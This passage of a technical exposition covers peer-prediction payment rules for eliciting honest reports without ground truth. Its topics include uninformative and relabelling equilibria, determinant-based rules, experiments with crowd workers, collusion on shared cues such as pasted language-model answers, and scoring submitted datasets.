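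The proof uses the fact that a strategy in the simpler game is a probability for each report, such as "say *g* 70 per cent of the time". A provider in the original game can use the same probabilities whatever signal she sees, and every uninformative strategy has this form. If all the others play this way, her signal doesn't help her predict their reports. Her pay depends only on the reports, so each report earns her the same expected amount in both games. A strategy is therefore a best reply in one game exactly when it is a best reply in the other.

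John Nash proved that a game with finitely many players and actions always has an equilibrium if players may randomise. So whenever the number of possible reports is finite, there is an equilibrium in which nobody's report depends on what she observed. Waggoner and Chen's corollary also covers continuous reports, such as probabilities between 0 and 1, if the payments vary continuously with the reports. It also covers every detail-free rule that always has an equilibrium. Such a rule has an equilibrium even when providers observe nothing, and the same play remains an equilibrium when they do observe something, because the payments haven't changed.

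Knowing the information structure doesn't let the designer avoid this result. Asking about many items doesn't help either, because ten answers can be treated as one longer report. But the theorem doesn't determine how much the uninformative equilibrium pays, so a designer can still try to make it unattractive.

### Swapping the labels

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that no detail-free rule can guarantee that honesty pays strictly more than every other equilibrium, because providers can all agree to swap the names of the signals.

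Suppose that good items are rare, with a prior of 0.2, and every provider reports *b* after seeing *g* and *g* after seeing *b*. The resulting reports have exactly the same distribution as honest reports when good items are common, with a prior of 0.8. A detail-free rule must pay the same in both cases. Let $W$ be the providers' total expected pay. If honesty always paid strictly more than swapping, then

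$$W(\text{honest, common}) > W(\text{swap, common}) = W(\text{honest, rare}) > W(\text{swap, rare}) = W(\text{honest, common}),$$

which is impossible. The equalities hold because the reports have the same distribution, and the inequalities are the assumption under test.

Swapping labels is also as stable as honesty, because a provider whose peers swap when good items are rare faces the same incentives as one whose peers are honest when good items are common. With more than two signals, repeating any relabelling enough times restores the original labels, so the same chain of inequalities leads back to where it started. Asking for forecasts doesn't help, because providers can swap the labels in those too.

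In practice, relabelling is a smaller worry than constant reporting. Everyone has to adopt the same swap, which Kong and Schoenebeck consider unnatural and risky, and a buyer who realises what has happened can still recover all the information. The proof also assumes that the same rule must work for both priors, so it doesn't apply to a buyer who knows that most items are good.

A more realistic aim is for honesty to pay strictly more than every other strategy except relabelling. Kong and Schoenebeck come close to this for a single question, with three or more providers who share a prior. As in the Bayesian truth serum, providers report forecasts as well as signals and earn more for accurate forecasts. A provider also loses money if she and a peer report the same signal but different forecasts. These rules alone would reward providers for always reporting *g* and forecasting that everyone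 else will too. The design therefore splits the providers into two groups and subtracts each group's earnings from the other's, so that the providers as a whole gain nothing from such coordination.

It then adds a bonus that depends only on two other providers and rises when both their signals and their forecasts differ. A provider can't affect her own bonus, so it doesn't change her incentives, but a group that always reports *g* earns no bonus. Honesty then pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which all providers use the same strategy, except those that only relabel the signals. Equilibria in which providers use different strategies can still pay more, but their possible advantage shrinks towards zero as the number of providers grows.

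### Paying for agreement beyond chance

When providers report on many similar tasks, a much simpler solution is available. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, from *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), pays 1 if two providers' reports on a shared item match, and subtracts 1 if one provider's report on a second item matches the other's report on a third, unrelated item. Providers don't know in advance which items will be used for which comparison.

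Reports on unrelated items match only by chance, so the subtraction removes, on average, the agreement the two providers would reach by reporting *g* at their usual rates without looking at the items.

In the running example, two honest providers match on the same item with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On unrelated items, they match with probability 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.565. Each expects to earn the difference, 0.115.

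| What the two providers do | Match on the shared item | Match on unrelated items | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.680 | 0.565 | 0.115 |
| Both always report *g* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both report *g* at random, 68 per cent of the time | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always reports *g* | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other swaps the labels | 0.320 | 0.435 | −0.115 |
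| Both swap the labels | 0.680 | 0.565 | 0.115 |

Always reporting *g* is still an equilibrium, as Waggoner and Chen's theorem requires, because every strategy earns zero when the peer always reports *g*. But this equilibrium now pays less than honesty. If there is any chance that the peer is a trusted person who reports honestly, a provider does better to inspect the item and tell the truth, as long as the payments are large enough to cover the effort.

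The rule also lowers the cost of motivating inspections. If an inspection costs ten cents, the buyer has to pay more than about 87 cents per unit of score. Adding 1 to every score keeps payments from falling below zero and brings her average cost to about 97 cents per report, compared with $1.71 under the original peer-prediction rule. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty remain the best-paid equilibrium even if providers differ in accuracy or use different strategies for different items.

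To see why nothing beats honesty here, define for each pair of signals

$$\Delta(s, s') = \Pr(s, s') - \Pr(s)\Pr(s'),$$

which is positive when the two signals occur together more often than chance would predict. In the running example, $\Delta$ is 0.0576 for two matching signals and −0.0576 for two different ones. A provider's expected pay is the sum of $\Delta$ over all the pairs of signals that lead to matching reports. Honesty includes both positive terms and neither negative one, and no strategy can produce a larger sum. The rows and columns of $\Delta$ each add up to zero, so the total is always zero if either provider ignores her signal.

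### Three or more signals

When there are more than two possible signals, paying for exact agreement can reward providers for reporting different signals as the same one. Suppose two providers label photographs as "ape", "monkey" or "leopard". Half the pictures show leopards, which everyone recognises. The rest show primates, which each provider is equally likely to call an ape or a monkey, and the two agree on 60 per cent of them. Honest providers match on 80 per cent of shared pictures and 37.5 per cent of unrelated ones, so they earn the difference, 0.425. If they both call every primate an ape, they match on all shared pictures and half of unrelated ones, and earn 0.5.

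Shnayder and colleagues show that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule avoids this problem if seeing one signal always makes every other signal less likely for the peer. They tested this condition on 325,523 grades that students in large online courses gave one another on 104 questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. When one grader gives an essay two out of five, for example, another is more likely to give it three, which violates the condition.

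Their alternative, the Correlated Agreement rule, counts two reports as a match whenever $\Delta$ is positive for the corresponding signals. "Ape" and "monkey" now match, so honest providers earn 0.5. Calling every primate an ape also earns 0.5, so providers no longer gain by it, but they don't lose by it either. Shnayder and colleagues distinguish two guarantees, which treat such ties differently:

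- A rule is strongly truthful if no pair of strategies pays more than honesty, and the only pairs that pay as much are those in which both providers relabel the signals in the same way.
- A rule is informed truthful if no pair of strategies pays more than honesty, and any pair that pays as much has both providers' reports depending on what they saw.

Correlated Agreement is informed truthful in every information structure with related signals. The proof is the same as before, because the score for honest reporting includes all the positive values of $\Delta$ and none of the negative ones, while ignoring the signal earns zero. The designer must know which pairs of signals are positively related. Shnayder and colleagues offer a version that learns this from the reports, with an approximate guarantee.

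They consider informed truthfulness enough in practice, because it gives providers a reason to inspect the pictures and no reason to lie afterwards. A buyer who needs apes distinguished from monkeys might want strong truthfulness instead, but no table of scores for pairs of labels can make the rule strongly truthful for these pictures, even if the designer knows the whole information structure.

Suppose a table makes it costly for one provider alone to swap "ape" and "monkey". Then the two matching pairs, ape–ape and monkey–monkey, must score more in total than the two mixed pairs. If both providers call every primate an ape, or both call every primate a monkey, matching pairs replace all the mixed ones. Averaged over these two choices, the scores involving leopards don't change. The two choices therefore pay more on average than honesty, so at least one of them pays more than honesty.

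### What the determinant adds

Yuqing Kong found a way around this by scoring several items jointly. The smallest version of the rule in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) uses four items and two signals. The designer divides the items into two pairs and scores each pair:

- The score is 1 if the providers both report *g* on one item and both report *b* on the other.
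- It is −1 if they disagree on both items, with each provider reporting *g* once and *b* once.
- It is 0 otherwise.

Each provider's pay is the product of the two scores. In the running example, honest providers average 0.115 on each pair, so they expect to earn 0.115², or about 0.013.

In general, the designer divides the items into two sets. For each set, she tabulates how often each combination of reports occurred, and she pays the product of the two tables' determinants. The determinant of a two-by-two table is the product of the entries on one diagonal minus the product of the entries on the other. With $C$ possible signals, the rule needs at least $2C$ items.

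The proof uses the fact that determinants multiply. Let $U$ be the table of joint probabilities of the two providers' signals, and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be tables of their strategies, with the probability of each report after each signal. The expected pay is then proportional to

$$(\det S_1)^2 (\det U)^2 (\det S_2)^2.$$

The determinant of a strategy lies between −1 and 1 and reaches those limits only for honesty and relabelling. A provider who flips each report with probability 0.1 has a determinant of 0.8, so she earns 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the honest amount. A provider who always reports *g* has a determinant of zero and earns nothing.

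The peer's strategy only multiplies a provider's pay by a nonnegative factor she can't change, so honesty is a best choice whatever the peer does. If the peer is honest and $\det U$ isn't zero, honesty pays strictly more than any strategy except relabelling. Kong calls this combination dominant truthfulness. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule lacks it, because the best reply to a peer who swaps the labels is to swap them too.

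Kong's rule needs no knowledge of the information structure, and it pays each provider at least as much when everyone is honest as under any other combination of strategies. It also rewards providers for telling apes from monkeys. The determinant of $U$ in that example is 0.00625, and merging the two labels reduces the determinant of the reports to zero. Earlier rules achieved dominant truthfulness only with infinitely many tasks. Many of them paid for mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that the usual form of mutual information can't be estimated without bias from any fixed number of samples.

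Because the determinants are squared, however, a provider who is the only one to swap *g* and *b* earns exactly as much as an honest one, whereas Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would make her lose money. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that strict truthfulness with many tasks requires the designer to be able to tell what a provider's reports mean.

The payments are also noisy. With four items, honest providers in the running example earn 1 about 3 per cent of the time, lose 1 about 1.7 per cent of the time and otherwise get nothing. More items reduce the relative noise, and Aznag and colleagues study how quickly it falls. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2021) constructs a family of similar rules and shows that the determinant may not be the best of them at motivating effort.

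The proof assumes that each provider uses the same strategy for every item and that only the signals connect one provider's reports with another's. A shared cue violates the second assumption.

### Do people choose the honest equilibrium?

Miller and colleagues expected honesty to be the natural equilibrium for people who can't easily communicate or who prefer to tell the truth. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this in an experiment with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

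In the game, the players were children collecting sweets at Halloween. In each round, the group visited one of two equally likely types of house. One type gave out M&M's 20 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent; otherwise, both gave out gummy bears. Each player privately received a sweet and told a clown it was one kind or the other. The clown paid each player according to everyone's claims. Players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' past claims, but couldn't talk to one another. They received one dollar plus their average payment per round, which ranged from $0.10 to $1.50.

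The experiment compared four peer-prediction rules, with about 100 games for each. Two based each player's pay on one other player's claim. The other two used groups of four and based each player's pay on the claims of all three other players, so the researchers could pay less for unanimous claims.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that settled on uninformative play | Games that settled on honesty |
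|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay most | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Three players, equal pay for both sweets | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players, unanimity not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | 11% on random claims, under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| Four players, unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

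In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a fixed $0.90 per round. Two thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with 15 to 20 per cent under three of the peer-prediction rules.

When coordinating paid well, many groups coordinated without communicating. When both sweets paid the same, they favoured gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and some players later said this was deliberate. The last row of the table is the most discouraging for the theory, because no group settled on honesty even though it paid more than three times as much as unanimous claims. Players did avoid unanimity, and they earned $0.57 on average, more than they would have if everyone had been honest.

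These results are weaker evidence about jobs that take effort, because the players received their signals without doing any work, so a fixed fee gave them no reason to cut corners. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that Gao and colleagues told players only the payoffs, whereas a real buyer would explain that honesty is an equilibrium. The instructions even made clear that false claims were acceptable. The fixed-fee players also played alone, unlike the rest, so the payment rule may not explain the whole gap in honesty. All four rules paid for one item at a time, so the experiment didn't test the many-task rules that make uninformative play worth nothing.

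Other studies are more encouraging. Gao and colleagues describe an anonymous 2012 survey by John and co-authors that asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices. Those paid by the Bayesian truth serum admitted to more of them than a control group. This suggests greater honesty, although nobody could check the answers. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Faltings and co-authors in which uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem. Participants had many possible answers to choose from, which makes it harder to settle on the same one without communicating. Shnayder and co-authors also simulated providers who gradually move towards better-paid strategies, and found honesty much more stable under rules that make it the best-paid outcome.

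*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of more than 25 such mechanisms, finds that the evidence for their effect on honesty is limited and generally weak. In one 2020 trial it covers, which used peer prediction for long-range forecasts, every group recruited through Mechanical Turk did worse than random guessing. The review attributes part of the difficulty to the mechanisms themselves, most of which are too complex to explain easily to participants, and suggests testing simpler ones.

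## What happens when providers share a cheap cue?

Under the many-task rules, providers who ignore the items earn nothing. But providers can look at each item and still report something other than what the buyer asked about. For example, two graders who give high marks to long essays will agree about every essay without judging its quality. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't remove this agreement, because their marks vary together with the length of each essay.

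### Prejudice in place of knowledge

Buyers of labels often estimate each worker's reliability from how often she agrees with the others, and stop hiring those who disagree. *Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) models this as a game in which workers want to look well informed so that they keep the job. In one example, a professor's teaching assistants mark exams without seeing one another's marks. If each assistant expects the others to favour neat handwriting, each has a reason to favour it too. Similarly, when a foreign word sounds like a word in the translators' own language but means something else, a translator who knows this may still give the obvious but wrong translation because she expects most of the others to give it.

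In the model, each item has a true label. Every provider receives a prejudice, which carries no information about that label, and informed providers also receive a signal that does. Each provider submits one label. The mechanism then lists the providers it takes to be informed and truthful, and everyone wants to be on the list. Della Penna and Reid consider mechanisms that succeed when most providers are informed and truthful and the rest guess at random. They describe three equilibria:

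- Everyone guesses at random. This one is fragile, because two providers who switch to the prejudice are enough to make everyone else follow.
- Informed providers tell the truth, and the others guess.
- Everyone reports the prejudice.

The impossibility proof compares two worlds. In the first, all providers are informed and truthful, so a successful mechanism lists them all. In the second, everyone reports the prejudice, which has the same distribution as the honest reports in the first world. The mechanism receives the same reports, so it must list everyone again, although nobody has told the truth.

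The theorem covers only mechanisms that sort providers into two groups based on one label from each. It doesn't address what a buyer could achieve by varying the payments or asking for forecasts. The formal model also doesn't fully match its own examples, because it draws each provider's prejudice independently, while neat handwriting looks neat to every marker. Providers who reported independent prejudices would agree only by chance and earn nothing under a many-task payment. A cue can undermine those payments only if it varies from item to item and several providers perceive it the same way.

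### A free signal beside the costly one

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) models such a cue. Each provider can observe two signals about an item. The high-quality signal is what the buyer wants, and it takes effort to obtain. The low-quality signal takes no effort, is identical for all providers and is unrelated to the item's quality, such as the number of grammatical mistakes in an essay or the decor of a restaurant.

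They call a mechanism universal if it is detail-free and works for any number of providers from three upwards. A mechanism can elicit a signal if honest reports of that signal form an equilibrium. An equilibrium is Pareto-dominant if every provider does at least as well in it as in any other. The paper proves two theorems:

- For every universal mechanism, there is an environment with at least two elicitable signals in which the truthful equilibrium is not Pareto-dominant.
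- If the high-quality signal costs every provider something and the low-quality signal is free, then for every universal mechanism there is an environment in which another equilibrium Pareto-dominates the truthful one.

The proof of the first theorem has two cases. In the first, one elicitable signal pays every provider at least as much as another and pays some providers more. If the buyer wants the worse-paid signal and the better-paid one is the cue, the providers do better by reporting the cue. In the second case, no two signals are related in this way. Honesty still doesn't dominate the cue, because either the two equilibria pay the same or some providers earn more in one and others earn more in the other. The proof has to count a tie as a failure because a fixed fee pays the same in every equilibrium.

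The second, shorter proof assumes that the cue has the same joint distribution across providers as the signal the buyer wants. Reports of the cue then earn as much as honest reports, and providers avoid the effort of inspecting the item. If the two signals are unrelated, neither helps a provider predict reports of the other, so reporting the cue and reporting honestly are both stable equilibria.

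Knowing the distribution of the wanted signal would not help the designer here, even though the theorem is stated for universal mechanisms. When everyone reports the cue, the reports have exactly the distribution she expects from honest providers, so she would need to know something about the cue itself.

Each theorem requires only one bad environment per mechanism, and that environment might be contrived, but suitable cues are easy to find. Providers who see the same description of an item can hash it, putting the text through a fixed formula whose output looks random, and use the result as a shared coin toss. More simply, they could report *g* whenever the item's name starts with a letter from A to M. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown tested universal designs from a dozen papers against an evenly distributed cue. Reporting the cue Pareto-dominated honesty in all of them, even when inspecting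 the item took no effort, although for designs that ask for forecasts the result assumes a symmetric scoring rule.

### What a shared cue earns

Suppose half the items in the running example come in a red box, whatever their quality. Two providers report *g* for every red box and *b* for every other box. The table shows what they earn under the many-task payment.

| What the two providers do | Match on the shared item | Match on unrelated items | Expected pay |
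|---|---|---|---|
| Both inspect and are honest | 0.680 | 0.565 | 0.115 |
| Both report the box colour | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One is honest, the other reports the box colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both inspect without ever making a mistake | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The subtraction in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule removes all the earnings of providers who always say *g*, but only half the earnings of providers who report the colour. Those who report the colour incur no cost and still earn more than four times as much as honest providers.

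Better inspections would not close the gap between honest reporting and reporting the box colour. Even providers who inspect flawlessly score only 0.32, because most items are good and two accurate reports often match by chance. The rule rewards agreement about something that varies, and box colour varies more than quality does. Paying more per unit of score doesn't help either, since it multiplies both payments by the same factor. At 87 cents per unit, honest providers just recover the ten-cent cost of an inspection, while those who report the colour earn about 43 cents.

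Reporting the colour can earn more than honest inspection even when the colours are unevenly split or hard to see. If a fraction $q$ of the boxes are red, reporting the colour earns $2q(1-q)$, which is more than honest inspection earns for any $q$ between about 0.06 and 0.94. If half the boxes are red, reporting the colour still earns more when each provider identifies it correctly only 75 per cent of the time.

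Other many-task rules have the same weakness. Kong's four-item determinant rule multiplies two scores of this kind, so it pays 0.25 for reporting the colour and 0.013 for reporting honestly. The rules that Aznag and colleagues study pay, on average, the mutual information between two providers' reports, whatever those reports are about.

Shnayder and colleagues gave a condition under which a cue can't make providers better off under their Correlated Agreement rule. The positive entries of $\Delta$ for the wanted signal must add up to more than those for any cue, such as the number of syllables per word in an essay or the colour of a picture's top-left pixel. With $K$ possible answers, a perfectly shared cue that takes each value equally often has a total of $1 - 1/K$ (0.8 on a five-point scale), which is the highest total any signal can have. A hash can serve as such a cue, so the condition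 never holds if providers can agree on one.

### Would providers settle on the same cue?

Providers gain from reporting a cue only if others report it too. As the table shows, a provider who reports the box colour earns nothing when matched with an honest one. If a fraction $x$ of her possible peers report the colour and the rest are honest, she expects to earn $0.5x$ by reporting the colour and $0.115(1-x)$ by reporting honestly. Reporting the colour earns more once $x$ exceeds about 19 per cent, even if inspections are free. If the buyer pays twice the minimum needed to cover the cost of an inspection, the threshold is about 9 per cent.

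The ESP Game relies on random matching, which makes it harder for friends to collude because they are unlikely to be paired with each other. But both members of every pair can see a cue attached to the item, so random matching doesn't stop them from coordinating on it.

A buyer can also try to make honesty the obvious choice by asking a clear question and explaining that honest answers pay well if others are honest too. This may work when the others can answer the question. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who expects to be compared with them may say Florida too, even without collusion. Urging everyone to be honest doesn't change this, because she still expects the others' honest guess to be Florida.

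Providers have many cues to choose from and may not settle on the same one, which is the best reason for optimism. Suppose they divide equally among five unrelated cues, each as evenly split as the box colour. A provider then shares a cue with her peer one time in five and earns 0.1 on average, slightly less than honest providers earn among themselves. Providers who share a cue also have to agree on what it means. If half of them report *g* for red boxes and the other half report *b*, they earn nothing on average. They would therefore need an explicit agreement to use a hashed title. Essay length is more dangerous because most people would associate longer essays with better ones.

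Once such a convention exists, it can be very stable. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the standard for passing an essay drifts when graders have finer impressions than they can report. A convention of passing every essay of more than 500 words would not drift, because both graders can count the words, so neither has to guess what the other saw.

Which equilibrium people would choose is largely an open question. Della Penna and Reid conjecture that when informed and uninformed providers are equally numerous, the group is more likely to settle on whichever of the two signals is more predictable. The many-task payment counteracts this tendency because it pays more for a cue that is hard to predict without looking at the item. The Halloween experiment can't answer the question because its players had no visible feature of the house to coordinate on.

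### Paying only for what the cue leaves out

Della Penna and Reid noticed that a mechanism with access to the prejudice can identify the providers who report it. Kong and Schoenebeck based a payment rule on a similar idea in their 2018 paper.

In the main example, graders can assess an essay's length, writing and quality. Half the essays are long, regardless of quality, and every grader sees the length without error. The writing is good in 80 per cent of the good essays and bad in 80 per cent of the bad ones. A grader judges the writing correctly 90 per cent of the time, but the quality only 70 per cent of the time. Under a rule that pays the mutual information between two graders' observations, a grader who checks only the length earns 0.693. Checking the writing as well raises this to 0.919. Also judging the quality, which is what the teacher cares about, raises it to 0.931, an increase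 of little more than 1 per cent.

Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying for each kind of information separately. Graders report their view of the quality and, optionally, their easier impressions of length and writing. The quality component then pays only for agreement that remains among essays with the same reports on length and writing. On that measure, a grader who judges the quality scores 0.0115 and one who stops at the writing scores 0.0041. The difference is small, but the designer can now increase the weight on the quality component without also rewarding the easier signals. If judging the quality takes the two most efficient graders five units of effort each, a weight of about 424 on that component makes it worthwhile for them.

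This breaks the symmetry on which the impossibility proof depends, because the designer can treat cheap information differently. It works only if people who do the careful work also know what a quick reader would think. The expert who knows about Maine can also predict that others will say Florida, but a specialist may have less idea of what novices notice. The designer must either know how the kinds of information are ordered or have enough tasks to learn the order. Her list of cheap signals must also be complete. If graders submit a hash of the title as their quality rating, length and writing don't predict that rating, so the graders can still earn the full quality payment for agreeing.

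### Answers pasted from a language model

Crowd workers who paste their tasks into the same language model share a cue without having to coordinate. The model can produce answers in the buyer's format, so the workers don't need a convention for translating the cue into a report.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study that found that up to 40 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used language models for a summarising task. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) cites estimates that 15 to 21 per cent of peer reviews at recent top venues show signs of language-model use, which may range from polishing a sentence to writing the review. Buyers can disable copying and pasting or show the questions as images, but *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) concludes that these measures only reduce the problem.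 Software that looks for machine-written prose is little use when workers answer by ticking a box.

Unlike the designer in the impossibility theorem, the buyer can query the model herself. Zhang and colleagues use this to adapt the Correlated Agreement rule. They group the questions by the answer the buyer got from the model and apply the rule within each group.

If the buyer records the box colours and compares red boxes only with red boxes, providers who report the colour match on every item in the group, so the subtraction removes all their earnings. Honest providers still earn 0.115, because the colour is unrelated to quality.

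Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the buyer's copy may differ from the worker's. Suppose a model's usual answer is unrelated to the truth, equally likely to be *g* or *b*, and returned 90 per cent of the time. Workers who paste answers from separate runs would earn 0.32 under the ordinary rule. If the buyer conditions on one run of her own, they earn 0.115, exactly what honest inspection earns. If she runs the model three times and conditions on the majority answer, they earn 0.035.

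Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees that cover different kinds of cheating. The first covers every strategy, including blends such as doing the work and then answering "yes" if either the worker's own judgment or the model's answer is "yes". Under this guarantee, no strategy beats honesty by more than a margin that depends on how much correlation remains after conditioning on the buyer's answers. The margin can be large. With two possible answers, a remaining correlation of one percentage point throughout would allow a gain of up to 0.28, more than twice what honesty earns in the running example. They also show that some margin is unavoidable, because for any remaining correlation between the workers' copies there is an information structure in which blending earns more than honesty.

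The second guarantee covers only workers who answer some questions honestly and paste or guess the rest. Honest answers then earn the most if, after conditioning, honest answers from two workers are more strongly related than a pasted answer is to an honest one or to another pasted one.

They checked these conditions on two collections of human judgements. In one, Mechanical Turk workers labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, workers and experts chose the response they preferred from each of 10,461 pairs written by models. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, supplied the pasted answers. The conditions for the first guarantee generally failed, because two runs of the same model remained related even after the researchers conditioned on a third. The weaker condition generally held when the buyer and the cheats used the same model. Before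 conditioning, GPT-4's answers were more closely related to a human expert's than two experts' answers were to each other. After conditioning on another GPT-4 run, the two experts' answers were more closely related.

The researchers then replaced some workers with simulated cheats. Some pasted GPT-4's answers, some guessed, and some gave the most common answer almost every time. The next table shows the probability that a genuine worker scores higher than a cheat, averaged over random mixtures of the three types. In the worst tenth of trials, the probability was at or below the figure in brackets.

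| Task | Simple agreement | Correlated Agreement | Correlated Agreement conditioned on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferred answers | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

Conditioning made little difference on the first three tasks but a large difference on the fourth, where the ordinary rule sometimes did worse than chance, ranking cheats above genuine workers. The buyer may not need the model's answer to every question, since answers to half of them were usually enough to beat the ordinary rule, and answers to a fifth were sometimes enough. But the test measured only detection, with simulated cheats and no payments, so it doesn't show how real workers would respond to conditioning.

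A buyer may not know which model the workers use. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score for each likely model and using the lowest. They also found that older methods work well when cheating workers are few or use different models, because their answers then differ from the crowd's. But different models may provide less variety than they seem to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that correlated errors reduce a panel of nine language-model judges to the equivalent of about two independent votes.

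Correlated errors also matter when the providers are language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate models by measuring how much one model's answer helps a second model predict a third model's answer. A mistake shared by the first and third models can improve that prediction, just as a shared correct answer can.

Conditioning on a model's answers makes sense for human workers only if they know something the model doesn't. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, across tasks from 14 published papers, language models agreed with human annotators about as much as the annotators agreed with one another. The 165 crowd workers recruited for the study agreed with the annotators less, even though the study disabled copying and pasting.

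Human answers can add information even when a model agrees with each provider as often as the providers agree with each other. In the running example, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time agrees with them this often, but if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, honest providers still score 0.085 after conditioning on its answers. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, they score only 0.031, and the buyer has to pay more than $3.24 per unit of score to cover a ten-cent inspection. Zhang and colleagues add that if models become much better than people, the remaining agreement among human workers may consist mostly of shared human mistakes, which the rule would then reward.

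## What changes when the report is a whole dataset?

Until now, each provider has chosen an answer from a short list, and the buyer has known how many answers to expect. A hospital that submits patient records decides both how many rows to send and what they contain. If the buyer doesn't know how many patients the hospital treated, the hospital can invent, copy, drop or alter rows. A row quota doesn't help, because a hospital with too few real patients can make up the rest.

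The many-task rules are of little use for whole datasets because they need providers to report on the same items, and two hospitals, for example, usually have different patients. Treating each dataset as one long answer doesn't work either. Kong's determinant rule needs at least twice as many independent tasks as there are possible signals. Twenty yes-or-no records can form more than a million different datasets, so the rule would need more than two million tasks.

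### Scoring a dataset as a forecast

Chen, Shen and Zheng instead assume a statistical model in which all the datasets depend on the same unknown parameter $\theta$, such as the bias of a coin or the coefficients of a regression. The buyer knows the prior distribution of $\theta$ and can calculate the posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$, the updated distribution given a dataset $D$. The rule is therefore not detail-free, although the buyer doesn't have to model everything about the data. In a regression of blood pressure on age, for example, she doesn't need to know how old each hospital's patients tend to be, as long as their ages carry no information about $\theta$.

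Let $D$ be one provider's dataset and $D'$ all the others' data. The provider receives

$$\log p(D' \mid D) - \log p(D').$$

The first term is the log of the probability that someone holding $D$ should give to the others' data. The second is the log of the probability those data had before anyone saw $D$. A dataset therefore earns more the better it predicts the rest. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed this payment in 2018 for eliciting forecasts, and Chen and colleagues apply it to datasets. The buyer can calculate it from the posteriors alone, because

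$$\frac{p(D' \mid D)}{p(D')} = \sum_\theta \frac{p(\theta \mid D)\, p(\theta \mid D')}{p(\theta)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum if $\theta$ is continuous.

To see why honesty is an equilibrium, suppose the others are honest. The provider can't affect $\log p(D')$, so only the first term matters to her. If she submits a false dataset $\tilde D$, the buyer in effect scores the forecast $p(\cdot \mid \tilde D)$ with the logarithmic rule. That rule is strictly proper, so her expected pay is highest when the forecast matches her own belief, $p(\cdot \mid D)$, and submitting $D$ achieves this. A false dataset costs her

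$$\sum_{D'} p(D' \mid D) \log \frac{p(D' \mid D)}{p(D' \mid \tilde D)},$$

which is never negative and is zero only if the two forecasts are the same. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

The buyer doesn't need to know how many records the provider really has, because extra records make the forecast more confident. On average, an honest provider earns the mutual information between her dataset and everyone else's.

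### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose the buyer wants to estimate how often a coin lands heads, and at first considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. If a provider reports $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the report implies a probability of $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$ that the next flip will be heads. Statisticians call this the beta-Bernoulli model because the posterior for the bias is a beta distribution.

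The provider has flipped the coin four times and seen three heads and one tail. Her peer has flipped it twice. She assigns a probability of 0.476 to the peer having seen two heads, 0.381 to one of each, and 0.143 to two tails. Before anyone flipped the coin, each result had a probability of one third.

| What the provider submits | Pay if the peer has two heads | Pay if the peer has one of each | Pay if the peer has two tails | Expected pay |
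|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.357 | 0.134 | −0.847 | 0.100 |
| Every flip twice: 6 heads, 2 tails | 0.423 | 0.136 | −1.117 | 0.094 |
| Every flip ten times: 30 heads, 10 tails | 0.499 | 0.125 | −1.517 | 0.069 |
| The tail dropped: 3 heads | 0.693 | −0.223 | −1.609 | 0.015 |
| The tail changed: 4 heads | 0.762 | −0.336 | −1.946 | −0.043 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She loses something with every lie in the table, but she loses only 0.006 by submitting each flip twice. The share of heads in her data stays the same, so the predicted probability of heads on the next flip rises only from 0.67 to 0.70.

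### Which lies cost nothing

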